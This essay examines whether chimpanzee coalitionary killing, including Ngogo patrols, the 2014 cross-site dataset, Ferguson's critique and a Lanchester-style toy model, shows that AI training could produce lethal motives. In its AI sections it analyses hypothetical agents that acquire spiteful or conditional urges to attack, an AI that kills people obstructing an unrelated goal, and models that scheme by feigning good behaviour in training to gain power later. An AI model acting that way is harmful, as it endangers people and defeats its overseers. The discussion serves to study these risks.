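# Evolved killing in chimpanzees and humans as a precedent for lethal motives in trained AI

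## What the argument from evolution claims

According to the argument from evolution, AI development could produce a system that wants to kill even if nobody intended it, just as natural selection produced animals that seek out and kill members of their own species. Natural selection has no aims. It is the process by which heritable traits spread when they help their bearers survive and reproduce. Developers build modern AI systems with a different process, but it also changes a system bit by bit according to results.

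Chimpanzees are the main example, because groups of males sometimes raid their neighbours and kill them. Biologists use the term coalitionary killing when several individuals act together to kill a member of their own species. In *Killer species*, Wrangham (2004) counts chimpanzees, wolves and humans among the few species that often kill their neighbours, and argues that selection has favoured a readiness to do so in all three. For example, a male chimpanzee and several allies near the edge of their territory might find a lone male from the next community, and he might join the attack that kills the stranger. The claim that he wanted the stranger dead could mean several things, which lead to different expectations about AI.

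### Selection, fitness and adaptation

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Philosophers have found unusual cases that these conditions do not fit, but the conditions are good enough for chimpanzees. If male chimpanzees differ in how readily they join an attack on a lone stranger, sons resemble their fathers in this, and the readier males leave more offspring on average, then readiness to attack becomes more common over the generations.

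A standard textbook model puts numbers on this. Let a gene come in two versions, A and a, and let A make its bearers readier to attack. (Real behaviour depends on many genes.) Write p for the share of A in the population and q for the share of a, and let each w stand for the relative reproductive success of animals with that pair of versions. The share of A in the next generation is

p′ = (w_AA p² + w_Aa pq) / (w_AA p² + 2 w_Aa pq + w_aa q²)

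If one copy of A gives a 1% reproductive advantage and two copies give 2% (invented figures), A goes from 10% of the population to about 10.09% in one generation and reaches half in roughly 220 generations. The formula contains only frequencies and rates of reproduction. It has no term for purpose or killing, so the result depends on whether bearers of A leave more descendants, whatever the reason.

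Those rates measure fitness, an organism's expected contribution of gene copies to later generations. Symons (1990) points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that fitness is not the number of offspring an individual happens to have. If a falling branch kills one of two identical brothers before he has any young, the brothers still had the same fitness.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised its bearers' fitness in the past. Symons requires that the trait's advantage over the alternatives played a significant causal part in producing it. So an attack might benefit the male today without being an adaptation for killing. It might instead be a by-product, a trait that selection did not favour but that accompanies one it did. Perhaps fierceness won males high rank within their own community, and it also leads them to attack strangers at the border.

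If killing is an adaptation, the AI training to worry about is training that rewards killing or something like it. The precedent would still matter if killing is instead a by-product of fierceness, because training that rewards some milder form of aggression might then be enough to produce lethal motives.

### Why a trait evolved and what moves the animal

The question of why the male attacked has two correct answers, one evolutionary and one proximate. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, separates evolutionary explanations, which cover a trait's history and its past effects on fitness, from proximate ones, which cover the mechanism and how it develops in the individual. His example is fever, which a patient can have without knowing either explanation. The proximate explanation describes how the body detects certain cues and adjusts its temperature, and the evolutionary one describes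 the advantage that fever gave.

The evolutionary explanation for why the male at the border attacks is that ancestors who joined such attacks left more descendants. The proximate explanation is the sight of a lone stranger, the presence of allies and whatever feelings these stir up in him. Wrangham says explicitly that killers do not have to understand the evolutionary logic, and thinks that chimpanzees may attack because they find it exciting. He also mentions fig wasps: the first male to emerge in a fig immediately tries to kill any other males he finds there, presumably without thinking about his descendants.

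LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* quotes the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers". Human taste buds evolved where calories were scarce, and people with plenty to eat still prefer cheeseburgers to lettuce. Similarly, a male chimpanzee could go on attacking lone strangers where the attacks no longer benefited him. The argument about AI relies heavily on this difference between what evolution selected for, which was reproduction, and what the animal pursues.

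### Three readings of "lethal drive"

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it serves another goal. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who takes the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate and no longer wants the keys. We can test whether a goal is instrumental in the same way, by removing the end it serves and seeing whether the agent still wants it.

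A lethal drive, in the broadest sense, is any built-in motive that tends to produce killing. Bostrom (2012) warns in a note on AI motives in *The Superintelligent Will* that the word "drive" can mislead, because it suggests an inner tug that willpower can resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. For chimpanzees, "lethal drive" could mean any of the following.

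- **Killing as a terminal goal.** The male wants the stranger dead and has no further reason. He would go to some trouble to bring such deaths about, and if the stranger fled and never came back, he would not have got what he wanted.
- **A conditional motive to attack.** A conditional motive is active only when certain cues are present. A lone stranger and several allies set off an urge to attack, and without the allies the urge never arises. The male may have no idea of death at all. He may want only to hit and bite, and the stranger dies of it.
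- **Killing as a means.** The male wants the fruit trees across the border and understands that a dead rival cannot defend them. If he could have the trees without a fight, he would leave the stranger alone.

The terminal and conditional readings overlap. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. A vengeful agent fits that definition because it wants the harm for its own sake, though only after someone has wronged it. So it helps to ask separately whether an agent wants the harm for its own sake and whether the motive needs a trigger.

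Researchers who study aggression also distinguish reactive from proactive aggression, terms that describe the attack more than the goal behind it. Reactive aggression is an impulsive, emotional attack in response to a threat or provocation. Proactive aggression is a deliberate, unprovoked attack made to gain something. If the stranger had charged first, the male's response would have been reactive. An attack on a stranger who is trying to slip away looks proactive, but we can't tell from that label alone whether the male has the gain in mind or only the pleasure of attacking.

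### How developers train AI systems

A modern AI system learns its behaviour from data instead of having developers write it by hand, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describes training as tuning the parameters to minimise a cost function, which measures how far the outputs are from what the developers asked for. The usual method is gradient descent. A computer works out how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) compares this to going downhill in a landscape where height stands for error.

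The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge collections of mostly human text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that this gives the model broad knowledge of the world but does not make it follow instructions. Later stages often include reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when a high score follows it. This training adjusts the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common version in which the language model writes answers and a second model, built from people's preferences, scores them.

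A hypothetical case shows how the chimpanzee precedent bears on AI training. Suppose a developer trains software agents in a simulated forest and scores each one on the fruit it gathers, and agents that disable a lone competitor tend to gather more fruit afterwards. Reinforcement learning will then strengthen attacks on lone competitors, even though the score counts only fruit. The trained agent might pursue fruit and attack only when that helps, or it might have an urge to attack anything that is alone. Both kinds of agent would behave much alike in training. Developers choose the training objective, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that they cannot directly specify the objective a model acquires.

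### The argument in four steps

1. Natural selection has no aims, so it never aimed at killing.
2. Selection nevertheless gave some animals motives to kill their own kind, under conditions where killing paid.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that produced those motives.
4. Therefore AI training could give a system motives to kill.

Premise 1 follows from how selection works, and it is hard to see what evidence would overturn it. It is included to counter the objection that an AI would want to kill only if someone had designed it to. The premise still allows that killing affected who reproduced, as it did if premise 2 is right.

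**Premise 2** is a claim about history. Its best-known version is the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which proposes that selection favours killing rivals when superior numbers make it low-risk for the attackers. Wrangham adds that there must be strong competition for resources, so that weakening a neighbour brings more land and food. The premise gains support if attackers nearly always outnumber their victims, and if their communities go on to win territory and raise more young. It loses support if the killings are a response to human disturbance, or if the benefits are too small to have affected selection. The anthropologist Ferguson, in *Born to Live*, accepts that chimpanzees can make war and have done so, but disputes that evolution predisposed either them or humans to it.

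Even defenders of the premise do not usually mean that evolution produced a standing wish to kill. In *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham attribute war to several evolved psychological mechanisms that respond to conditions, rather than to a single "instinct". Such mechanisms are much closer to a conditional motive than to a terminal goal. Selection can also reduce aggression. Some researchers think humans evolved to show less reactive aggression without a breeder selecting for it, a process they call self-domestication.

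**Premise 3** is the weakest step as it stands, because "the relevant respects" could cover almost anything. Evolution and training are alike in that both keep what works, whatever the motive behind it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with squirrels that hoard nuts. But the philosopher Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that a gene's effects help determine how common it will be in later generations, whereas a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This counts against the idea that such models will develop self-serving motives in use, but less against the idea that they picked up such motives earlier, in training.

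Macé and colleagues make the premise more testable by naming ways training could favour spite. A wish to harm might make an agent's threats credible, so that others give way. A system might learn the wish from human examples of pointless retaliation, or by generalising badly from a milder lesson. Training might also select for the wish directly. If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring agent in a group, an agent can win by lowering its rivals' scores. Premise 3 would be weaker if developers rarely train systems this way, or if trained agents stop attacking once it no longer benefits them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further and argues that direct evidence about trained models should now far outweigh such a broad analogy, which seems right where that evidence exists.

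The case that an AI might kill as a means to some other goal hardly depends on the argument from evolution. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from the same supplement, gives the example of a robot that has no survival instinct but keeps out of the way of a truck because a smashed robot cannot fetch coffee. By the same reasoning, an AI could kill people who stood in the way of an unrelated goal without hating them. Whether it would do so depends on its goals and planning, and chimpanzee behavior is little evidence about either.

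### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The "could" in step 4 covers two different claims. The weak one is that it is possible for a process to produce a mind with a motive to kill without aiming to. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without using biology. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, though he adds that a logically possible combination may not be easy to build. If premise 2 is true, animals add an actual case in which a process with no such aim produced a motive to kill.

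The strong conclusion is that ordinary AI training makes lethal motives likely. One precedent cannot establish this, because it does not show how often such motives arise. Counting the goals that a mind could have does not establish it either. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which is about models that feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, explains that training actively selects among the possible goals. If each of 100 updates ruled out half of the remaining goals, about one in 10³⁰ would survive. Lethal motives could therefore be common among possible minds and still almost never result from training that works against them.

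However, training can only act on behavior that it elicits. If nothing in a model's training data resembles a chimpanzee's encounter with a lone stranger at the border, a motive to attack only in such situations would not hurt the model's training performance and could persist unnoticed. But nothing in training would have rewarded the motive either, so the strong conclusion needs another explanation of where the motive came from.

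## How chimpanzees raid and kill their neighbours

A community of chimpanzees shares a territory. Males stay in the community they were born in, whereas most females leave for a neighbouring one in adolescence. The members of a community are seldom all in one place. They travel in parties that form, split up and merge again, which primatologists call fission–fusion. A chimpanzee near the edge of the territory may therefore be alone, or have only one or two companions, when a large party of males arrives from a neighbouring community.

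Chimpanzee communities are hostile to one another across most or all of the species' range, according to Watts, Muller and colleagues (2006) in *Lethal intergroup aggression by chimpanzees in Kibale National Park, Uganda*. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that most contacts between communities are exchanges of calls over a distance. The most detailed accounts of violence come from Gombe in Tanzania, where the primatologist Jane Goodall worked, and from Ngogo in Uganda's Kibale National Park.

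### A border patrol

*Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees* (2001) describes 52 patrols that Watts and Mitani followed at Ngogo between 1996 and 1999. The community had at least 144 members, including 24 adult males, the most that researchers had found in any community. The males patrolled about once every ten days. Males at Gombe patrolled less than half as often between 1977 and 1982, and their patrols had been most frequent in the years when they repeatedly attacked one neighbouring community.

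Patrols begin without a visible threat. In *Chimps* (2005), a news item about the Ngogo researchers' work, Mitani describes males who get up without warning, form a single file and silently leave the others. The average patrol at Ngogo had 13 members, about nine of them adult males and the rest nearly all adolescent males. Females almost never came along at Ngogo, but adult females joined more than half of the patrols at Taï in Ivory Coast.

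A male who was present when a patrol set off joined it about 77% of the time. The keenest patrollers were also keen hunters of red colobus monkeys. Pairs of males who groomed each other and sided with each other in fights tended to patrol together, and Watts and Mitani suggest that a male takes the risk of patrolling more readily among companions he trusts. However, these links became weak once the researchers accounted for how often each male patrolled, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.17.

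On the way, the males keep close together, make almost no sound and usually don't eat. Every so often they stop in a tight cluster to look and listen. They inspect other chimpanzees' nests and the places where others have eaten fruit, and sometimes sniff the ground.

Patrols often find nobody. The Ngogo males heard or met neighbours on 19 of the 52 patrols and attacked on only seven. Several times they ran away. The largest patrol, with 19 adult and 8 adolescent males, fled when it heard calls from what seemed to be a big party. On another occasion, six males heard calls and sat waiting, then fled when the callers attacked them ten minutes later. The Ngogo males' own attacks were on females, some with young. Two infants died, but Watts and Mitani saw no adult killed in those years.

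When males attack an adult, one or more usually try to hold the victim still while the others beat and bite, which probably limits the attackers' own injuries. Larson (2026), in *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'*, reconstructs one such killing at Ngogo in 2019. A patrol of about 13 adults reached a 36-year-old male called Basie as the light was fading. Three surrounded him in his tree, and when he jumped down, ten chimpanzees piled onto him and bit him. He then walked slowly back towards the middle of his territory, helped by BF, an old male who had been close to him for more than a decade. Basie lay down bleeding that night and was nearly lifeless the next morning.

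After a patrol, the males stay alert until they are well inside their own range. Once there, they sometimes put on a loud display, which Watts and Mitani take as a sign that the patrol had gone deep into a neighbour's land.

*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* reports no stalking or other hunting behaviour in attacks within a community, and in four of the five that observers saw from the start, the victim had approached the attackers. In attacks between communities, the attackers nearly always travel to the victim, which makes it hard to explain raids as chance encounters between irritable animals. But a male who searches for neighbours may not set out to kill one. He may want to find out where they are, and feel an urge to attack only if he finds one alone. Patrols often end in flight or without incident, which fits this explanation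 better than a constant desire to kill neighbours.

### Fifty years of records

Showing how common killing is takes more than individual stories. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) pooled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 communities of bonobos, the other species in the genus *Pan*. Summed across communities, the records cover 426 years of observation for chimpanzees and 92 for bonobos.

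The team counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, in 15 of the 18 communities. Observers saw 58 of them, and the team inferred another 41 from strong evidence, such as a body with many bite wounds. The remaining 53 were only suspected, for instance because a healthy animal had vanished. The main analyses left out the suspected cases, so they rest on 99 killings rather than the 152 reported in headlines.

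Males made up 92% of the attackers and 73% of the victims. Females who attacked without males killed only young infants. In 62 of the 99 cases the victim came from another community, although chimpanzees meet their neighbours far less often than their companions. At Kanyawara, another community in Kibale, observers recorded such meetings on 1.9% of the days they followed the chimpanzees. If that figure held everywhere, killings of outsiders per day of contact would be nearly ninety times as frequent as killings of companions per ordinary day. This calculation is crude, but even with a large error, outsiders would still be at much greater risk.

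Wilson and colleagues could count the adults and adolescents on both sides in 30 of the killings between communities. The attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of 8 to 1, and the ratio ranged from 1 to 32. The typical defending side had no males. Attackers came upon mothers with infants more often than isolated males, and sometimes they pulled the infant away and let the mother live even though they seemed able to kill her too. So lone male strangers, the usual example in discussions of chimpanzee raids, are not the most common victims. The 8 to 1 figure comes only from encounters that ended in a death, so it doesn't show how often males with the same advantage left their neighbours alone.

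The team found one suspected killing among bonobos and no confirmed ones. Eastern chimpanzees clearly killed more often than bonobos. Western chimpanzees killed at a slightly higher rate than bonobos, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Did people cause the killing?

Hardly anyone disputes that chimpanzees kill each other, but there is disagreement about why, as The New York Times' *Lethal Violence in Chimps Occurs Naturally, Study Suggests* (2014) reported. One group of critics attributes the killing to human influence. If they are right, that would undercut premise 2 of the argument from evolution. The raids would then be a different sort of precedent, showing what an evolved mind can do in conditions that its ancestors never met.

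Margaret Power made the broadest version of this argument in 1991. Researchers at Gombe and at Mahale, also in Tanzania, had fed the chimpanzees but restricted their access to the food, and Power argued that the resulting frustration changed their whole society. She blamed feeding for the killings, male dominance, closed groups, territorial behaviour and monkey hunting. Researchers have since seen all of these in chimpanzees that nobody fed. Power relied heavily on an early study at Ngogo that recorded no patrols, but Watts and Mitani point out that the chimpanzees there were still too shy for researchers to follow on patrol.

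Later critics added other kinds of disturbance. In an essay for ProSocial World, the anthropologist Robert Sussman and the primatologist A. R. Halloran argue that logging, farming, hunting and disease crowd chimpanzees together and put them under extreme stress. Ferguson argues more narrowly that deadly conflict between communities mostly comes from competition for food, and that people have usually made the competition worse.

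Wilson and colleagues tested whether human impact predicts killing. Their three measures of human impact were whether people had regularly fed the community, how large the protected area was, and how disturbed the site was. Each site's director scored the disturbance from 5 to 20 without seeing the other directors' scores. The team also chose three variables that should predict killing if an evolutionary explanation is right, which were the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the chimpanzees were eastern or western. They then fitted 16 statistical models, each using some of these variables to predict how many killings a community had committed, and adjusted for how many years it had been studied.

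To compare the models, they gave each one a weight:

w_i = exp(−Δ_i/2) / Σ_j exp(−Δ_j/2)

Here Δ_i is how far model i falls behind the best model on a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra variables. The weights of all 16 models add to 1. The best model used only the number of males and the density, and its weight was 0.40. The model with all three human-impact measures was 3.8 points behind, which gave it a weight of 0.059. The ratio of these weights is the 6.8 to 1 advantage that Wilson and colleagues report. Three other models built from the evolutionary variables ranked between these two, and together with the best model they had 93% of the weight.

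Evidence from individual sites also counted against the human-impact view. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo, where nobody had fed the chimpanzees and disturbance was relatively low. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the most heavily altered site. Bossou is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because its small, isolated population may have had few neighbours to fight.

The ratio of 6.8 to 1 compares two models in a set of 16, and isn't the odds that killing is an adaptation. With only 18 communities, the estimates also depend on which data are included. The table shows when the 95% confidence interval for each variable's effect excluded zero.

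| Data in the analysis | Number of males | Population density | Any human-impact measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed and inferred killings by chimpanzees | Yes | Yes, barely | No |
| Same, without Ngogo | No | Yes | No |
| With suspected killings added | Yes | No | No |
| With bonobos added | Yes | No | No |

Only the right-hand column is steady, and it supports the negative conclusion. The positive conclusion is less secure because neither the number of males nor density holds up under every change.

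Calling the number of males and population density evolutionary variables is also problematic. The models predict the total number of killings in a community, not the number per male. Averaged over all the models, ten extra males roughly double the expected total. Going from ten males to twenty would do the same if every male were equally likely to kill, whatever his reason. Density may also reflect human disturbance. Sussman and Halloran describe a site in Sierra Leone where chimpanzees live unusually close together, probably because people have cleared forest elsewhere, sometimes more than 100 kilometres away. A disturbance score for the site itself might not reflect that clearing at all. Wilson and colleagues found no significant link between density and their disturbance scores, but 18 communities are too few to rule one out.

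The pattern of who kills whom is the better evidence for an evolutionary explanation. Human disturbance alone gives no reason to expect males to travel to another community's land and attack mainly when they greatly outnumber the other side.

### Ferguson's reply

Ferguson answered the study as soon as it came out, in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*. He objected that two of the five parts of the disturbance score, harassment by people and the loss of predators, were unrelated to violence in any case he had studied. He also argued that a single score for habitat damage could mislead, because early logging at Budongo in Uganda had improved the food supply when more productive trees grew back. He preferred to reconstruct the history of each site and look for changes in human activity before each outbreak of violence.

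Wilson and most of his co-authors then replied in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, published by the science journalist John Horgan. They argued that feeding chimpanzees is neither necessary nor sufficient for killing. They had evidence of lethal attacks at seven of the eight sites where nobody had provided food, and killings continued at Gombe and Mahale long after feeding stopped. They also warned that without fixed measures, a historian can always find some disturbance to blame after the fact. This is a fair worry about Ferguson's method, but his objection to their scores is also fair, because a poor measure of human impact would fail to predict killings even if human impact mattered.

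Ferguson is more convincing when he argues that the killings are spread unevenly over time. Excluding infants, the data contain 29 observed or inferred killings between communities, and 17 of them happened in ten years, during two bursts of violence at Gombe and Ngogo. In the other 416 years of observation, there was about one such killing every 35 years. An animal that killed whenever it could do so at little risk would presumably kill more often than that, unless low-risk opportunities are very rare.

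In a second reply, in Horgan's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*, Ferguson tried to work out whether killing weakens rival communities. He subtracted the number of males killed within the killers' own community from the number killed outside it. Leaving out the two bursts, which he now put at nine years, he counted nine grown males killed outside and eight inside, a net gain of one over 417 years. Adding infants known to be male changed this to a net loss of three. With the two bursts included, the gain was nine males over 426 years.

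Subtracting killings within a community from its killings of outsiders is a strange test. If a community's males kill a rival across the border in one year and one of their own in a struggle over rank in another, the second death is a loss, but it doesn't undo whatever they gained from the first. Observers also follow their own study community, so they probably miss more deaths among its neighbours, and they didn't know the sex of most infants killed in other communities. Still, Ferguson's figures show that chimpanzees kill members of their own community too often for any single theory about rival communities to explain all the killing.

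The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wilson and his co-authors concede in their reply that they have no definitive answer on whether the violence is adaptive. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* has since reported that females at Ngogo bore more young, and more infants survived, after killings that came with a gain in territory. Ferguson agrees that chimpanzees may fight over food in ways that help them survive, but he rejects the idea that they have an inborn tendency to kill outsiders whenever they outnumber them, even when nothing is in short supply.

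R. Brian Ferguson set out his full case for human causes of chimpanzee killing in his 2023 book *Chimpanzees, War, and History*, which examines every reported case of deadly violence. The many causes he lists in an interview with Horgan (2025), *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, include habitat loss, human diseases, population crashes, the release of captive animals and climate change. He also proposes that some males kill infants as a display when the ranking among males has broken down. By his count, chimpanzees have carried out a war-like series of killings only twice in nearly 500 combined years of fieldwork. With so many causes listed, hardly any site in Africa could count as undisturbed, so his theory is difficult to refute.

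### Companions become targets

The first of the two series of killings began after part of the Gombe community broke away to the south in the early 1970s and became the Kahama group. The rest became known as Kasakela, and its males repeatedly attacked their former companions in what Goodall called the Four-Year War. Ferguson counts five adult males and two adult females among the victims between 1974 and 1977. Because researchers had given the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, sceptics could attribute both the split and the killings to this feeding.

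The Ngogo community has also split, although nobody was feeding it bananas. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 years of observations of the community, the largest chimpanzee group on record. It had about 200 members at its peak, compared with a typical 50. It had long contained two loose clusters, Western and Central, but their members mixed freely. About 29% of the animals changed cluster from one year to the next, according to ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence*, and 44% of the infants born between 2004 and 2014 had parents from different clusters.

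In 2014 five older males and a female died, probably of a respiratory illness. Several of the males had friends throughout the community. A new alpha male took over in 2015, and on 24 June that year Sandel saw Central chimpanzees chase a fleeing Western party, which nobody at Ngogo had seen before. Normally the two parties would have mingled. Sandel told Scientific American, for its article *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, that the Western chimpanzees were approaching the Central ones but fell silent when they heard them, then ran away.

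The two clusters drifted apart over the next three years. The environmental news outlet Mongabay reports that the last infant with parents from both sides was conceived in March 2015 and that patrols between the two began in 2016. By 2017 the middle of the old territory had become a border. Smithsonian Magazine's *These Wild Chimps Have Been Fighting in a Civil War* recounts that Western chimpanzees badly injured the Central alpha that year, though he had once belonged to their cluster. Oxford's Department of Statistics describes how statisticians dated the break by combining records of which chimpanzees spent time together, groomed each other and patrolled together. Sandel and colleagues conclude that two separate groups existed by 2018.

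Over the next seven years, members of the Western group attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven of its adult males and 17 of its infants. Researchers saw some of these deaths and established others from physical evidence, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*. Another 14 adolescent and adult males from the Central group disappeared without any sign of illness, so the true number of killings may be higher. The confirmed deaths alone amount to about 3.4% of the group each year, more than 30 times the median rate in other populations.

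These killings are hard to blame on people feeding the chimpanzees, and the forest at Ngogo has been protected for 30 years. But the site doesn't quite meet Ferguson's standard for an undisturbed one. A respiratory epidemic introduced by people killed 25 of the chimpanzees in 2017, a year before the lethal attacks began. The two sides had been avoiding each other since 2015, so the epidemic can't have started the split, but it may have cut the last ties between them. Sandel also suspects that the group had grown too large and that males were competing harder for food and mates. Wilson, who took no part in the study, told Mongabay that broken friendships can't be the whole explanation, since something must have broken them. Before the split at Gombe, too, males with ties to both sides died and a new alpha took over, so it is impossible to tell from these two cases which change mattered most.

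At the time of the split, the killers' group was the smaller one, with 83 members against 107. Those totals include females and young, so they don't show which side had more fighters. A patrol only has to outnumber the chimpanzees it attacks, as when ten attacked Basie. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis is about such local advantages, which a smaller group can have repeatedly.

A male chimpanzee seems to treat another chimpanzee as an outsider once that animal stops associating with his group, even after years of grooming and patrolling together. Before the killings, the chimpanzees had changed who they spent time with. Basie had grown up with the chimpanzees that killed him, so he was not a stranger to them. Kinship alone probably did not decide who was an outsider either, because so many infants in the years before the split had one parent in each cluster that family ties must have crossed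 the new border.

If selection did favour an urge to attack outsiders, the urge was conditional on whom the males had learned to treat as outsiders, and that could change within a few years. The change was less complete in some animals than in others. BF, who stayed beside Basie through his last night, was also the last male to move between the two groups.

Wilson doubts that "civil war" is the right term, and Sandel himself has cautioned against it. Wilson sees a group that split and then fought, as neighbouring chimpanzee groups often do. On that reading, the killings were ordinary violence between communities, and the surprising part is how quickly the community split. Living in separate groups does not by itself lead to killing, however. Bonobos also form stable, distinct groups and can be aggressive, but their groups tolerate each other and cooperate, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees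 in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*.

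## What the killers gain

Many animals defend territories without killing their neighbours. Wrangham describes how redtail monkeys, which share the Kibale forest with chimpanzees, chase intruders at the border without killing them and feed right up to the edge of their territory. Chimpanzees mostly stay away from the edges of theirs. Redtails compete for food too, so competition alone can't explain why chimpanzees kill.

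The imbalance-of-power hypothesis attributes the difference to the risk to the attackers. In *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing*, Wrangham (1999) proposed that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for coalitionary killing of neighbours. The groups must be hostile to each other, and their parties must sometimes be so unequal that one can attack the other with impunity. He described the killing as expressing a drive for dominance over neighbours, which does not require a wish for their deaths.

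The killers benefit indirectly. Each death leaves the neighbours with one fewer fighter, so the killers are more likely to outnumber them in later contests over land. More land provides more food, which lets females raise more young. The size of the Kasekela territory at Gombe changed over two decades, and when it was larger, adults were heavier, females gave birth more often and more of their young survived. But Wrangham points out that any territorial animal should benefit from more land, including those that never kill.

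On this view, chimpanzees are unusual because they can often kill at almost no risk. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, attribute this to the way chimpanzees split into parties of varying size. A large party can attack when it finds a neighbour alone and leave when it doesn't. Wolves provide some support for this explanation. In Denali National Park in Alaska, 90% of the killings between packs happened in winter, when a lone wolf was forty times as likely as in summer to meet a party of three or more. Other conditions also change between summer and winter, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

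### A toy model of an attack

A simple model shows how numbers can turn a bad bet into a good one. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose that n males find a lone neighbour. Killing him brings a benefit B, which the attackers share equally, and each attacker faces an expected injury cost of C/n². Each attacker's net payoff is

B/n − C/n²

This is positive when n is greater than C/B.

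The square in the cost comes from Lanchester's laws, a set of equations for military combat that biologists have since applied to ants, lions and chimpanzees. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, explain the two main cases. If fighters can only meet in duels, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers. If they can gang up, its strength is proportional to the square of its numbers. Let x and y be the numbers of equally good fighters on the two sides, and let each side lose fighters at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

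dx/dt = −αy and dy/dt = −αx

It follows that x² − y² stays constant during the fight. A side that starts with k times as many fighters as its opponents and wipes them out keeps a fraction √(1 − 1/k²) of its members, so each member's chance of dying is 1 − √(1 − 1/k²), or about 1/(2k²). At 3 to 1, that is roughly 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 3 in a series of duels. At 8 to 1, the median ratio in recorded killings between chimpanzee communities, it is about 1 in 128.

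Against a single victim, k equals n, and C is half of what an attacker would lose by dying. If B = 1 and C = 6, an attacker who died would lose twelve times the whole value of the killing.

| Attackers | Share of the benefit | Expected cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.094 | +0.031 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.042 | +0.042 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.015 | +0.035 |

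Three attackers lose by attacking, but eight gain. Each attacker's payoff is highest in a group of twelve, because beyond that number an extra attacker reduces each male's share of the gain by more than he reduces the risk. If the males could only fight duels, each one's risk would fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attackers. Each would then get (1 − 12)/n, which is a loss for a group of any size.

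A male could inherit one of three rules: always attack a lone neighbour, never attack, or attack only in a party of more than six. If half of his meetings with lone neighbours happen when he is in a party of three and half when he is in a party of eight, always attacking gives him an average of −0.151 per meeting, never attacking gives him 0, and the conditional rule gives him +0.016. Males with the conditional rule would leave the most descendants, and the rule would spread. Constant attackers would do better than males who never attack only if more than 91% of the meetings happened in the larger party, and even then the conditional rule would do better. Selection on this kind of payoff therefore favours an urge to attack that depends on numbers and works against an urge to attack at every opportunity.

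Some evidence suggests that real chimpanzees behave like this. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) used data from experiments that played recorded calls to wild chimpanzees, and found that a model based on the square law predicted when they were willing to enter a contest. The model implies that when there are several chimpanzees on each side, they should enter only if they outnumber their opponents by at least 1.5 to 1. Killers also seem to face very little risk. Wrangham and Glowacki report that the worst wounds anyone has seen on killers were scratches.

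The square law fits human warfare less well. Johnson and MacKay concede that most battles fit the linear law better, because the weaker side can usually find ways to stop the stronger one from ganging up, such as fighting in a narrow pass. A chimpanzee whose attackers are holding him by the arms and legs can't do this. The toy model's greater weakness is that nobody has measured B or C in offspring, so we can't use it to work out how many males a real attack needs.

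### Land and births at Ngogo

The best evidence of what the killers gain comes from Ngogo, where males killed at least 21 members of neighbouring communities between 1998 and 2008. John Mitani and two colleagues reported in 2010 that the Ngogo community had then taken over some of its victims' land. Yong reports in *Chimpanzees murder for land* that Mitani saw 18 of the killings and inferred the other three from circumstantial evidence. Thirteen of the victims, four adult males and nine young, died in an area to the northeast. These 13 killings inflicted a death rate on the community there 23 to 75 times as high as in other chimpanzee groups. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into the area, expanding their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

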